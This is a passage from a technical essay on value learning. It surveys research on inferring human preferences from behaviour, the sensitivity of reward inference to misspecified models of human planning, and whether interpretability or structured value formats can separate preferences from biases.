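| Exact planner that assumes rationality | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted best was almost useless for finding out what people wanted. It differed from the method in the row above only in lacking the initial training on perfect planners. The exact planner predicted worst and found the rewards best. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers every method's prediction score but can't explain why the ranking by prediction is the reverse of the ranking by rewards found. This result demonstrates the problem of degenerate solutions by experiment rather than by proof. Restricting the planner made it possible to find the rewards, and better predictions did not indicate that a method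 had found them.

Shah and colleagues' full results are more favorable to their method than their own pessimistic assessment. They were pessimistic because replacing the exact planner with a neural network lowered performance by more than learning the biases raised it. But the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all 12 kinds of people, and with ordinary Boltzmann noise it fell to 8.7%. An exact planner is useful when its assumptions about the person are nearly right. They expected better networks to narrow the gap, but a better network would still need the near-optimal start or the known rewards.

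### How much harm can a small error do?

No planner will describe a person perfectly. Designers can make steady progress if improving the planner reliably improves the learned reward function, but if tiny errors in the planner can ruin that function, they may never know whether the planner is accurate enough.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found support for both possibilities. Their negative theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as the settings on a heating dial. Suppose someone sets the dial to 21.37 degrees and, under the machine's planner, this is evidence that they like warmth. We can invent a slightly different planner in which people who like the cold have a very high probability density at 21.37, but over a range so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes. Under that planner,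 the same setting is strong evidence that the person likes the cold. Hong and colleagues prove that such a planner always exists, however small the permitted difference, and that it can push the error in the learned reward past half of its largest possible value.

Nobody behaves like this, and Hong and colleagues regard the construction as unlikely to matter in practice. Their positive theorem excludes it by requiring "strong log-concavity". Roughly, as the person's liking for something increases, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. They also assume that the data point to a single best reward function. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

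(2/c) × (average divergence between the person's choices and the planner's predictions)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the average is over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

They also bound the divergence that a particular mistake can cause. If the machine gets the person's discount factor wrong, the bound is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

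For the two rooms, with rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 3.6. The divergence would be that large if a person always took an action to which the planner assigned a probability below 3%. So for patient people, the bound permits very bad predictions even when the discount factor is nearly right.

The experiments were more encouraging than this bound. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a simulated moon landing, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. Small errors in the assumed planner consistently led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the landing game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The estimate of the players' goals improved steadily as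 the assumed planner came closer to a computer imitation of them.

In all of these tests, the machine had to learn only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. A wrong assumption about how people plan could therefore shift the machine's estimate, but it couldn't lead the machine to infer a completely different kind of goal.

### Why close is not always close enough

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong's team measures error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for being in B are almost equal as numbers, but they make opposite behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the parts of a reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies (such as shaping), rescale what remains to a standard size, and measure the distance between the results. This distance is 0 if two reward functions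 rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in reverse.

Under this measure, Boltzmann rationality tolerates a person's errors if and only if the person behaves just as a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward function would. Most human biases don't meet this condition. Short-sightedness, for example, can make someone behave like a rational person with quite different tastes.

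They also prove that, for any continuous planner, a small error in the policy doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward function. A planner is continuous if its policies change gradually as the rewards change, as a Boltzmann planner's do. In the example of the two rooms, with β = 1, someone who values B at 0.001 more than A chooses B 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses B 49.975% of the time. Their policies are nearly identical, but the distance between their reward functions is 1.

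Someone who really has β = 1 and values B at only 0.001 more than A loses very little if a helper picks A. The measure counts this as total failure because it rescales weak preferences to the same size as strong ones. But the helper doesn't know β. If the person chose almost at random because they were exhausted, they could care a great deal about the outcome and still produce the same record.

A wrong discount factor can do serious harm to someone with clear preferences. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that an almost correct discount factor would give an almost correct reward function. Their later theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed, however close the two discount factors are. Suppose the machine assumes 0.90 and the person's true discount factor is 0.89. The machine can add 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward function it learns without changing the fit, because it regards this as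 shaping. But

0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

For someone with the true discount factor, only the part in brackets is harmless shaping. The rest is a real reward for arriving in s′. If Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −1,000, that reward is −10 for every hour that ends in B. A helper that planned with the correct 0.89 would then keep a person out of B even if they preferred it by 1 an hour. If the discount factors differed by only 0.0001, a Φ(B) of −100,000 would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for machines that are slightly wrong about where actions lead.

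There would be no reason for a learner to choose −1,000, and one biased toward rewards of small magnitude never would. The theorem concerns what the planner alone guarantees, with no restrictions on the reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that such restrictions could remove the dangerous alternatives. This works in the two-room example if the reward may depend only on the room in which each hour ends. Shaping is then impossible, and a person who chooses B 80% of the time has β(R_B − R_A) = ln 4 whatever the discount factor. But the restricted set must also contain the true reward function, and it doesn't for the person who paces for exercise.

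This largely reconciles the theorems with the experiments. Chan's team allowed 64 reward functions in its random worlds, and Hong's team had one unknown number to find. These restrictions left few of the rival explanations on which the negative theorems depend. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an approximate planner works with a tightly restricted reward function, but they aren't evidence that it is enough when people could want almost anything.

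### Biases in feedback to language models

Most of these experiments used simulated people in small worlds, but developers also usually assume Boltzmann rationality when they train language models on human feedback. Evaluators compare two answers, and the developers fit a score so that the odds of preferring one answer are the exponential of the difference in scores. If evaluators pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 80% of the time, the longer one scores 1.39 higher, whether the evaluators enjoy detail or mistake length for care.

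Lang and Forré's model of evaluators' beliefs relaxes this planner's assumptions by allowing evaluators to be wrong about what happened. A machine with the right account of their beliefs could detect that they overestimate how much care goes into long answers, and correct the scores. That account would not help with an evaluator who knows that the longer answer is no better but picks it out of habit at the end of a shift. To correct for habit or tiredness, the developers would have to add it to the planner and decide how much of the 1.39 to attribute to it.

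## Does it help to label the parts of the mind?

One evaluator may pick the longer answer from habit, and another because she likes detail. Their records may be identical, but their thought processes presumably differ. Armstrong and Mindermann gave their machine only behaviour as evidence. If it could also observe what happens in a person's head, it might find the part that holds their preferences and read them directly.

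### Three levels of knowledge

We can know an agent at three levels. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of its policy. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, that is, which modules there are and how they connect. This is like having the source code with every name replaced by random letters. Structured white-box knowledge adds tags for what each module does, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

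People have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to each other. We see a speaker freeze on stage and conclude that he is afraid, without knowing anything about his neurons.

Complete access to a system at one level gives complete knowledge at that level, so the difficulty lies in moving to a higher one. Engineers call inferring a system's workings from its inputs and outputs system identification, and many different internal structures can produce the same inputs and outputs. For example, adding a calculation whose result is never used changes the structure but not the behavior. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics were very different formulations of quantum mechanics, but physicists showed that they were equivalent. Engineers usually choose the model that suits their purpose. A straight line is good enough for many rough jobs, but not for calibrating a sensitive particle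 detector. They may also settle on a class of models in advance, or choose the simplest model. All of these methods work reasonably well because a wrong choice between models that behave alike does little harm to prediction.

### Matching a diagram

Suppose we look inside the person in the two rooms and find three unlabeled modules. The first two receive observations and send their output to the third, which produces an action. The first module tracks which room the person is in, and the second stores the information that B is the good room.

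A designer might require the tagged algorithm to match a diagram where observations update beliefs and preferences, and both feed the action selector. This is a type-level constraint on a whole mind, since it specifies how the parts connect but not what they contain. It still restricts the labels, because without it we could give any module any label.

But beliefs and preferences have identical connections in this diagram, so we can swap their tags and still match it. The person now "prefers" whichever room they are in and "believes" room B. The diagram also doesn't specify how big each module is or what it contains, so we can shrink "preferences" to a wire that passes on whatever it receives, or expand it to contain nearly the whole agent. These taggings reproduce the degenerate pairs.

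| What "preferences" contains | What "action selector" contains | Degenerate pair |
|---|---|---|
| A wire | Everything else, including the rule "always move" | Indifferent |
| Nearly everything, and it gives moving a score of 1 | "Take the highest score" | Greedy |
| Nearly everything, and it gives moving a score of −1 | "Take the lowest score" | Anti-greedy |

Simplicity favours these taggings because describing them doesn't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins. In an algorithm with 1,000 components, choosing one of three tags independently for each component takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so a full tagging could take about 1,600 bits. "Everything is the action selector, apart from two wires" needs only a handful. Favouring simplicity therefore helps us choose a white box but makes it harder to choose the right tags.

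### Asking more of a preference

The proposed remedy is to put more constraints on anything we label a preference. For example, preferences normally change more slowly than beliefs, so an observation should change the preference module much less than the belief module.

In the two rooms, this rule stops us from swapping the modules' tags, because the module that tracks the current room changes every hour while the one that favours B stays the same all year. The rule also excludes a "preference" wire that carries each new observation. It may not exclude the greedy tagging, because the stored rule "moving is worth 1" never changes either. It is more likely to do so in a real person, where a preference module that contained nearly everything would include memory and so change constantly. However, it would also count a person's lifelong knowledge of the building's layout as a preference and fail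 to count a sudden craving for toast.

A designer who went further and dropped the arrow from observations to preferences would be assuming an ideal agent, whose preferences don't change with what it sees. People are not ideal agents, and a single neuron running the wrong way, or a bit of memory shared by two modules, would make the whole method fail.

Adding requirements would leave fewer possible taggings. For people, these could include "sudden changes in preferences come with large personal crises", "red faces and shouting mean anger", or a judgement that one particular action shows a bias. Each requirement is a normative assumption or something close to it, and someone has to supply it, because observation can give us no more than the white box. With enough requirements, the description of a preference becomes so detailed that only a preference can fit it.

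How many assumptions about the parts of the mind a machine needs depends on how the mind is organized, and nobody has shown which of two scenarios is true. In the optimistic scenario, a few assumptions let the machine learn how humans understand each other, and it can then quickly sort a brain into plausible modules. In the pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that even a long list of worked examples can't separate them.

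### Perhaps preferences are not a part

Labelling assumes that there is a preference module to label. One objection is that the algorithm might have parameters a, b, c and d, while

preferences = f(a, b, c, d)

where only we onlookers ever calculate f. The person in the two rooms might have one circuit that responds to warmth, another that responds to noise and a third that gets bored after an hour. "Prefers room B" would then be our summary of all three, and no amount of searching would turn up a part that contains it.

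The reply is that this summary is also a labelled model, in the onlooker's head. Any white box is to some extent an onlooker's inference, and different labels may be useful for different purposes. That seems right, but it means giving up hope of simply reading preferences off the brain. Requiring the model to contain a preference module doesn't help either. We can take any algorithm, add a module that calculates f, and delete the module's output before anything uses it. The behaviour stays the same, but the model now has a part we can truthfully label "preferences".

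A second objection is that the argument from simplicity exaggerates how much complexity boundaries add. A program made of reusable modules is usually shorter than one full of copied code. Similarly, when hockey teams switch ends at the start of the second period, a description of the match that includes what each team is trying to do needs only one change, while a list of typical movements has to be rewritten from the beginning. If separating preferences from everything else is useful to people, it might be useful to a machine too.

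If the 1,000 components already form 20 modules, tagging the modules would take about 32 bits instead of 1,600. But 32 bits still makes a tagging about four billion times less likely under a simplicity prior. The objection therefore holds only if the modules are short to describe and also happen to separate preferences from the rest. Defenders of the original argument doubt that the best division for compression is also the best one for finding preferences. They suspect that this division looks natural to us because we already have a theory of mind, but they accept that it may be natural for machines too and that someone should test this.

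### The chess program with typed rewards

Types might mark the boundary. For example, a chess program might do all its ordinary work in integers but use floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions, to calculate its rewards. It might also use them for minimax, a search that looks ahead assuming the opponent always chooses the reply worst for the program. Someone who examined the program without its labels could then find the scores by looking for the floating-point instructions.

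This is information about the inside of the program that we couldn't get from its behaviour alone. But it exists only because of the programmer's habits. A programmer who counted in whole hundredths of a pawn would have left no such trace, and one who also stored the clock in floating point would have left a misleading one.

The type doesn't separate the reward from the planner either, since the search runs on the same kind of number. Suppose one move wins a pawn but lets the opponent take the queen, for a final score of −8, and a quiet move leads to 0. If we draw the boundary before the search, the reward is the value of a position, and the planner looks ahead to reach good positions. If we draw it after the search, the reward is −8 for the first move and 0 for the second, and a greedy planner picks the higher. The rewards are floating-point numbers in both readings. The second reading is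 close to the greedy pair, because it gives the highest reward to whichever move the program makes.

The sign is harder still, as the earlier pair of chess programs shows. A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, normally 0 for plus and 1 for minus, and the machine that runs the negated program reads this bit the other way round.

| | Ordinary program and machine | Negated program on the reversed machine |
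|---|---|---|
| Score for winning a pawn | +1 | −1 |
| Score for losing a queen | −9 | +9 |
| Sign bits in memory | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Rule | Take the highest score | Take the lowest score |
| Result | Wins the pawn | Wins the pawn |

The type tells us which numbers are scores, but not whether a high score is good.

The person who proposed this example concluded that rewards belong to our descriptions of a machine and not to the machine itself, and that we should look for the physical difference between good and bad experiences instead. One minus sign turns a map of a mountain upside down, but a ball that rolls down a real mountain is much simpler than a machine that climbs the mountain's inverse. Misery might differ physically from happiness in a similar way. If so, a machine that understood what unhappiness is like could work out the correct sign for the rewards. It would still need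 a reason to believe that people mostly avoid misery because it is bad. The proposer admitted to having no explanation of why evolution would have made people avoid the experiences that are bad, and called the whole argument sketchy.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* discusses this exchange and agrees that preferences are an interpretation. People share empathy machinery that makes some interpretations feel obvious. For a machine that lacks it, "everyone is fully rational" is a simpler account of human behaviour than the ones our empathy gives us. A superintelligent AI that had every video feed in the world and predicted people perfectly could still conclude that everyone is fully rational, and it would not be wrong.

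For the chess program, it is enough to adopt the convention that the selector always prefers higher scores. The negated program then becomes an ordinary one. If we applied the same convention to the restless person, we would be assuming that they wanted to leave B each time they left. But we were looking inside their mind to find out whether they wanted to.

### Alice's poker program

Two posts about an imaginary poker player make the best case for looking inside the mind anyway. In the original, *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Alice is playing against Bob, who has been betting confidently although only one combination of cards would let him win. She may want his money, or she may want to lose to him and win his affection. If she calls, which means matching his bet, she may want the money and expect to win, or want his affection and expect to lose.

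We could watch how Alice responds to flirting, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after a glimpse of Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* accepts that this would normally show whether she wants money or Bob, but only because we bring so many assumptions about people to what we see. Without them, an Alice who wants Bob could act in every situation exactly like one who wants money, though she wouldn't be human as we understand the word. A reader of the original story pointed out that when two desires are nearly equal, Alice may not know which one she has.

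*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* gives her an algorithm. One heuristic, h₁, estimates her chance of winning from the cards, as if Bob's hand were random. The other, h₂, estimates it from Bob's behaviour. Alice combines them:

P_win = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂

and calls if P_win > 0.5. Otherwise she folds, which means giving up the hand. A second version of Alice has < in place of >. Suppose that she has good cards, so h₁ = 0.9, and that Bob looks confident, so h₂ = 0.2.

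| a | Test | P_win | Action | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | > | 0.9 | Calls | Wants to win and expects to |
| 0 | > | 0.2 | Folds | Wants to win but expects to lose |
| 1 | < | 0.9 | Folds | Wants to lose but expects to win |
| 0 | < | 0.2 | Calls | Wants to lose and expects to |

Two of these programs fold and two call, but we would attribute different wants to the two programs in each pair, so the algorithm's internal steps contain information that her action doesn't.

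These programs agree only about this hand. If Bob looked worried and h₂ rose to 0.8, the two that fold would act differently, so a black-box observer could eventually tell them apart. The impossibility theorem concerns programs that agree about every hand. For example, suppose one program calls when h₂ > 0.5, and another calculates k = 1 − h₂ and calls when k < 0.5. With the second program, Alice is trying to lose if k is her estimate of her own chance of winning, but trying to win if k is her estimate of Bob's. Even an observer who can see the algorithm needs to know what k means to tell which she is trying to do.

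The same post raises this doubt about h₂. Alice might think Bob a skilled bluffer, so that his confidence suggests a poor hand. A low h₂ would then mean that she expects to win, and folding would be an attempt to lose. (The post describes h₂ as falling with Bob's confidence in one place and as rising with it in another, which shows how easily a sign goes astray.)

We would be more confident that h₂ really estimates Alice's chances of winning if it learned to give lower values for a style of betting after Bob turned out to have had good cards, or if it also took Alice's cards into account and gave higher values when they were better. On this view, a label gets its meaning from how a part connects to the world and to other parts, and with enough connections only a few meanings make sense.

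A harder case comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a clue and a teammate must guess the word. Bob gives the clue "aquatic" for "dolphin". Alice consults her map of how Bob associates words and picks "New York", which is on the coast. Her map gets less accurate with every round. Suppose the map is part of a larger model of Bob, which Alice uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him. Then it's more sensible to say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing than to rename the map "the opposite of Bob's map" and conclude that she is trying to lose. This is a sensible way to tell a mistake from a wish to lose, but it requires far more information than a diagram with three boxes provides.

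### From Alice to people

After the Alice posts, their author defined what to look for in a human brain. People make partial models of real or imagined situations and mark some outcomes in them as better or worse than others. A model with its marks is a "proto-preference", and a person's preferences are the result of combining these in a sensible way. Two brains with the same policy can contain different marks, so the definition avoids the theorem's limit. It relies on one normative assumption, that the marks correspond to what the person really wants.

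In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic replied that we would still need to know which models and marks are the person's own. When I imagine how you feel about spinach, my brain contains a small model of you, including your marks. A machine that mistook those marks for mine would conclude that I feel the same way about spinach as you do. Someone would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. The author thought they don't, though people's attitudes to their own reflexes might.

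Copying someone's marks also means copying the picture of the world they belong to. If my ideas about engineering are wrong, a machine that relies on my models will share my errors, and it may search through so many options that it finds strange cases in which my models give silly answers. The author proposed starting with clear cases. "If someone is drowning, I should help them" obviously applies in some situations, and a machine could act on it there with tools I have never heard of, while treating my preferences as weaker as the cases become less clear.

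The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would say reading brains this well couldn't be done within ten years, and the author conceded that some of his talk of neuroscience was closer to science fiction. The author also agreed that finding the assumptions people use to interpret each other is no easier than finding proto-preferences. Despite having listed six problems with the approach, the critic still considered it the most promising one for value learning.

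### Many explanations of one network

Artificial neural networks offer a fairer test than brains, because researchers can read and change every unit. If complete access to a tiny network isn't enough to determine what its parts do, there is little reason to expect it to be enough for a brain.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical operations compute XOR, such as "either, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers looked for the method the network used and the units that carried it out.

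They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the whole task alone. They found 85 perfect ones, each with about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates on average. They then started from an algorithm and looked for units that behaved like its intermediate steps. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Together, the two searches produced over 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden units, and most of these explanations contradict each other.

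As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't settle which interpretation was right, and Méloux and colleagues ask why a single extra unit should be a reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

These counts leave out the ambiguity over which activations count as 0 and which as 1. To avoid trivial repetition, the researchers assigned 1 to the larger activations by convention. That is reasonable for logic gates, but in a value learner, swapping the labels would turn R into −R.

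Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for the study of people, since a brain also uses the same parts for many jobs. But these were toy networks, and later results from real language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that models with up to 1.4 billion parameters still have multiple interpretations, but that the different circuits are functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the same premise and finds that its circuits are not interchangeable. The disagreement matters here because circuits that do different things might lead us to different preferences.

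Changing the parts one at a time, which requires white-box access, can distinguish between explanations that observation alone cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which a network copies its input into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Unit A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does unit B alone, so a preference for the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If B is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that leaves out B predicts 0. The same test on A rules out the explanation that leaves out A, so only the explanation with both units remains.

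### When the translator does the work

Interventions like this are the basis of causal abstraction, a popular way to check whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activity thought to hold some variable from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The variable may be spread over many units, so they first learn an alignment map that rearranges the network's activity into separate variables. This map plays much the same role as the ontology translation τ, since it translates the machine's states into our terms.

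Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, this test can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
3. Some activity in each layer can produce any given output.
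4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold for a person's brain and policy, every decomposition we can write as a suitable algorithm will pass. One map could find "wants room B" in the person, and another could find its negation in the same person.

In the experiments, the theorem's fifth assumption turned out to be unnecessary. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. The researchers applied the test to Pythia, a family of language models, including copies with random, untrained connections. Although these copies couldn't do the task at all, a flexible map still matched them to the algorithm with 100% accuracy.

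The second and third assumptions suggest how this can happen. Even a random network responds differently to each sentence, so a flexible enough map can in effect identify the sentence, compute the right answer, and put back whatever activity will produce that answer. This resembles the oversized action selector, except that the algorithm is now in the map rather than in any part of the agent.

Two restrictions helped. When the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data, its accuracy fell sharply. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activity, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's actual ability. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively persuasive but couldn't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network, so they too may have done some of the computation.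 There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

### Parts that nothing uses

Linear maps have since proved less safe than they looked. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". We could add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Like the deleted preference calculation, this neuron can't affect anything the model does.

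Some invented numbers show how a map can make the useless neuron look important. Suppose the neuron is at −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while the direction that controls the verb is at −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1). If the map treats the diagonal between the two directions as a single variable, copying its value from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (0, 2). The verb direction has gone from −1 to 2, so the model outputs "the man are". A researcher would see that changing the gender changed the verb and wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose verbs.

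The researchers trained linear maps on existing models and found such features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that the right behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. We could easily make the same error with a person. Their brain may register that room B has a window even if they don't care about it at all. If a map links that signal to one that moves their legs, we will wrongly conclude that they love windows.

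Two other 2026 papers find similar gaps. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a network and an algorithm, even when both are fixed.

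Even without a map, a group of neurons may appear to contain something that it doesn't. Goodfire, an interpretability company, described removing 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried similar interventions on groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 28 cases, intervening on the whole group changed the answer, and in 17 of these, intervening on either of two subsets with no neurons in common also changed it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

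In another experiment, a model answered questions about capital cities. Switching off 12 chosen neurons cut its lead for the right answer by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. When Yavuz instead replaced the chosen neurons' activity with their activity from questions about *other* capitals, the lead barely changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the question was, so the drop from switching them off was not good evidence that they encoded knowledge of capitals.

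Anyone who claims to have found the part of a person's mind that holds their preference for room B should run the same check, by copying in the activity that part shows when the person wants to go to a different room and seeing whether they go there instead. Silencing the part isn't enough, because silencing whatever keeps the person awake would also stop them from walking to B. The check requires at least one occasion on which we already know what the person wants.

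## Can the constraint govern how values are written down or learned?

A designer who looks for preferences in a brain or a trained network has to work with the structure already there. They have more control over the machine that learns a person's values. They can choose the language it uses to record those values, or train it to favour some methods of reaching an answer over others.

### A language for goals

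A table of rewards can hold any numbers, so it can even represent a want to do exactly what one does. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower format, in which each goal is a short program. The program scores a trace, which is a record of the states a person passed through and the actions they took. Because it scores the whole trace, it can express some wants that a reward for single steps can't. For the person who wants one regular room and doesn't mind which, a program could give the top score to any trace with at most one move.

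Davidson and colleagues adapted the language from a standard one for describing planning problems. It has words for relations between things, such as "holds" and "in", and words for the order of events, such as "once", "then" and "until". Every program must contain a section on how to play and a section on how to score. In simplified form, a program for throwing a ball into a bin looks like this:

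```
(preference throw-to-bin
  (then (once (agent_holds ball))
        (once (in_motion ball))
        (once (in bin ball))))
(scoring (count throw-to-bin))
```

The player gets a point each time the record shows them holding a ball, then the ball moving, then the ball in the bin.

To find out what such a language has to express, the researchers let people explore a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent single-player games with a scoring system. They translated 98 of these games into programs by hand. The games made physical sense. People threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. Five structures made up almost half of all the occurrences the researchers counted, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once.

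These games can't show that the language would cover other goals, because Davidson and colleagues kept revising the language as they translated the games into it. They also left out two games that were too complicated and six that were unclear. They doubt that there is an obvious way to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program.

A program can follow the grammar and still be a goal that nobody would have. To generate new games, the researchers trained a measure of quality on 89 features, using real games and randomly damaged copies of them, and then searched for programs that scored well. Sampling from the grammar alone worked much worse. A hundred people rated real and generated games without knowing which were which. Generated games of the same broad kind as a real one got ratings that did not differ significantly from those of real games on any of seven measures. Generated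 games of kinds that no participant had invented scored 1.4 points lower than real ones for human-likeness, on a five-point scale. So most of the information about what people might plausibly want came from the examples, and it was less reliable for games that differed more from them.

The language can also express "they want whatever they do". In the two rooms, a program that gives a point for each change of room is enough. But for someone with more complicated behaviour, a goal program has to list what they do, because it can refer to balls and bins but has no instruction for running a person. The language therefore removes the shortcut that keeps Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair short.

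To see how much this could matter, suppose that a person who wants to be in room B chooses between the two rooms 1,000 times and slips at random 50 times.

| Explanation | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| Wants to be in B (10 bits) and slips at random (286 bits to say when) | 296 |
| Wants to be in B except on 50 listed occasions, at 10 bits each | 510 |
| Wants each of 1,000 listed choices | 1,000 |

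The useful explanation is more than 200 bits shorter. It would not have this advantage in an unrestricted language, because a program could compress the list of 50 exceptions to about 282 bits. Davidson and colleagues did not attempt this kind of inference, though they suggest that their programs could be a starting point for inferring people's goals from behaviour.

The advantage disappears if the mistakes have a pattern. Suppose the person leaves room B whenever the phone rings, and always regrets it. The goal "in B, except when the phone rings" might take 20 bits and explains every choice, so the machine would conclude that the person wants to leave when the phone rings. A restricted language can therefore help with random slips, but the machine would still mistake a habit for a want. The restriction also doesn't help with the indifferent pair, whose goal program would be empty.

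### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) want to keep habits and compulsions out of models of human values. They object that a list of preferences shows what someone chose but not why. A person who puts work before friends looks the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists sometimes exclude choices influenced by addiction, but Edelman and colleagues point out that this requires an outside judgement about what counts as addiction. Plain text has a similar weakness, since people asked for their values may offer slogans, or principles as vague as "The AI should be fun".

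Their alternative is a family of "thick" models. The name comes from philosophy, where a thick term such as "courageous" both describes and praises, unlike a thin term such as "good", which only praises. Edelman and colleagues compare their constraints to a type system because the constraints limit what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. For example, a value might have to be part of living well and not just a means to it, which would exclude "acquiring wealth". It might have to come from a situation in which someone struggled over what to do, or remain attractive from many people's points of view, as honesty does. It might also have to improve on an earlier value, perhaps by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

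In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) turned one of these ideas into a working format. They start from "attentional policies", the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for a place that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Being open is only a means to having dinner, but the person cherishes the intimacy and sees paying attention to it as part of living well. Klingefjord and colleagues call such criteria constitutive, and define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together. They record each value on a card with a title, a summary and a list of criteria.

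This format can separate people whose behaviour is identical. Suppose two people pace between the rooms all day, one because walking helps her think and the other because he can't stop. Asked what she pays attention to, the first might describe moments when moving helps her find an idea, and say she would be sorry to lose them. The second might describe an urge he wishes would go away. Only the first would get a card, whereas a rule that rewards may depend only on rooms would treat them alike.

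The format alone doesn't exclude the useless answer. Someone could pay attention to "chances to do what I usually do", and it would fit on a card. The filter rejects it only if the person, when asked, says that it isn't part of living well. The filter therefore rests on the normative assumption that people's answers in an interview can be trusted. A smoker who has persuaded himself that smoking is part of his character would pass. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction between constitutive and instrumental criteria is a bit vague and do not try to defend it in full.

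### Testing the cards

They tried the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone curious about the weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when answering. If someone offered a slogan, it might ask about a choice they had made or a person they admired. 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with statements like "Abortion is murder".

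Participants also read stories, written by GPT-4, in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues combined the answers into a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links, where each link points to the value that most people thought wiser in a given context. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their own value was fairly placed.

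These figures show that people recognised themselves in the cards, but the study didn't test whether the cards separate values from compulsions. Its questions were about advice to strangers, where compulsions have little chance to appear. A better test would be to interview people who are trying to give up smoking or spend less time on social media, and check whether the habit gets a card.

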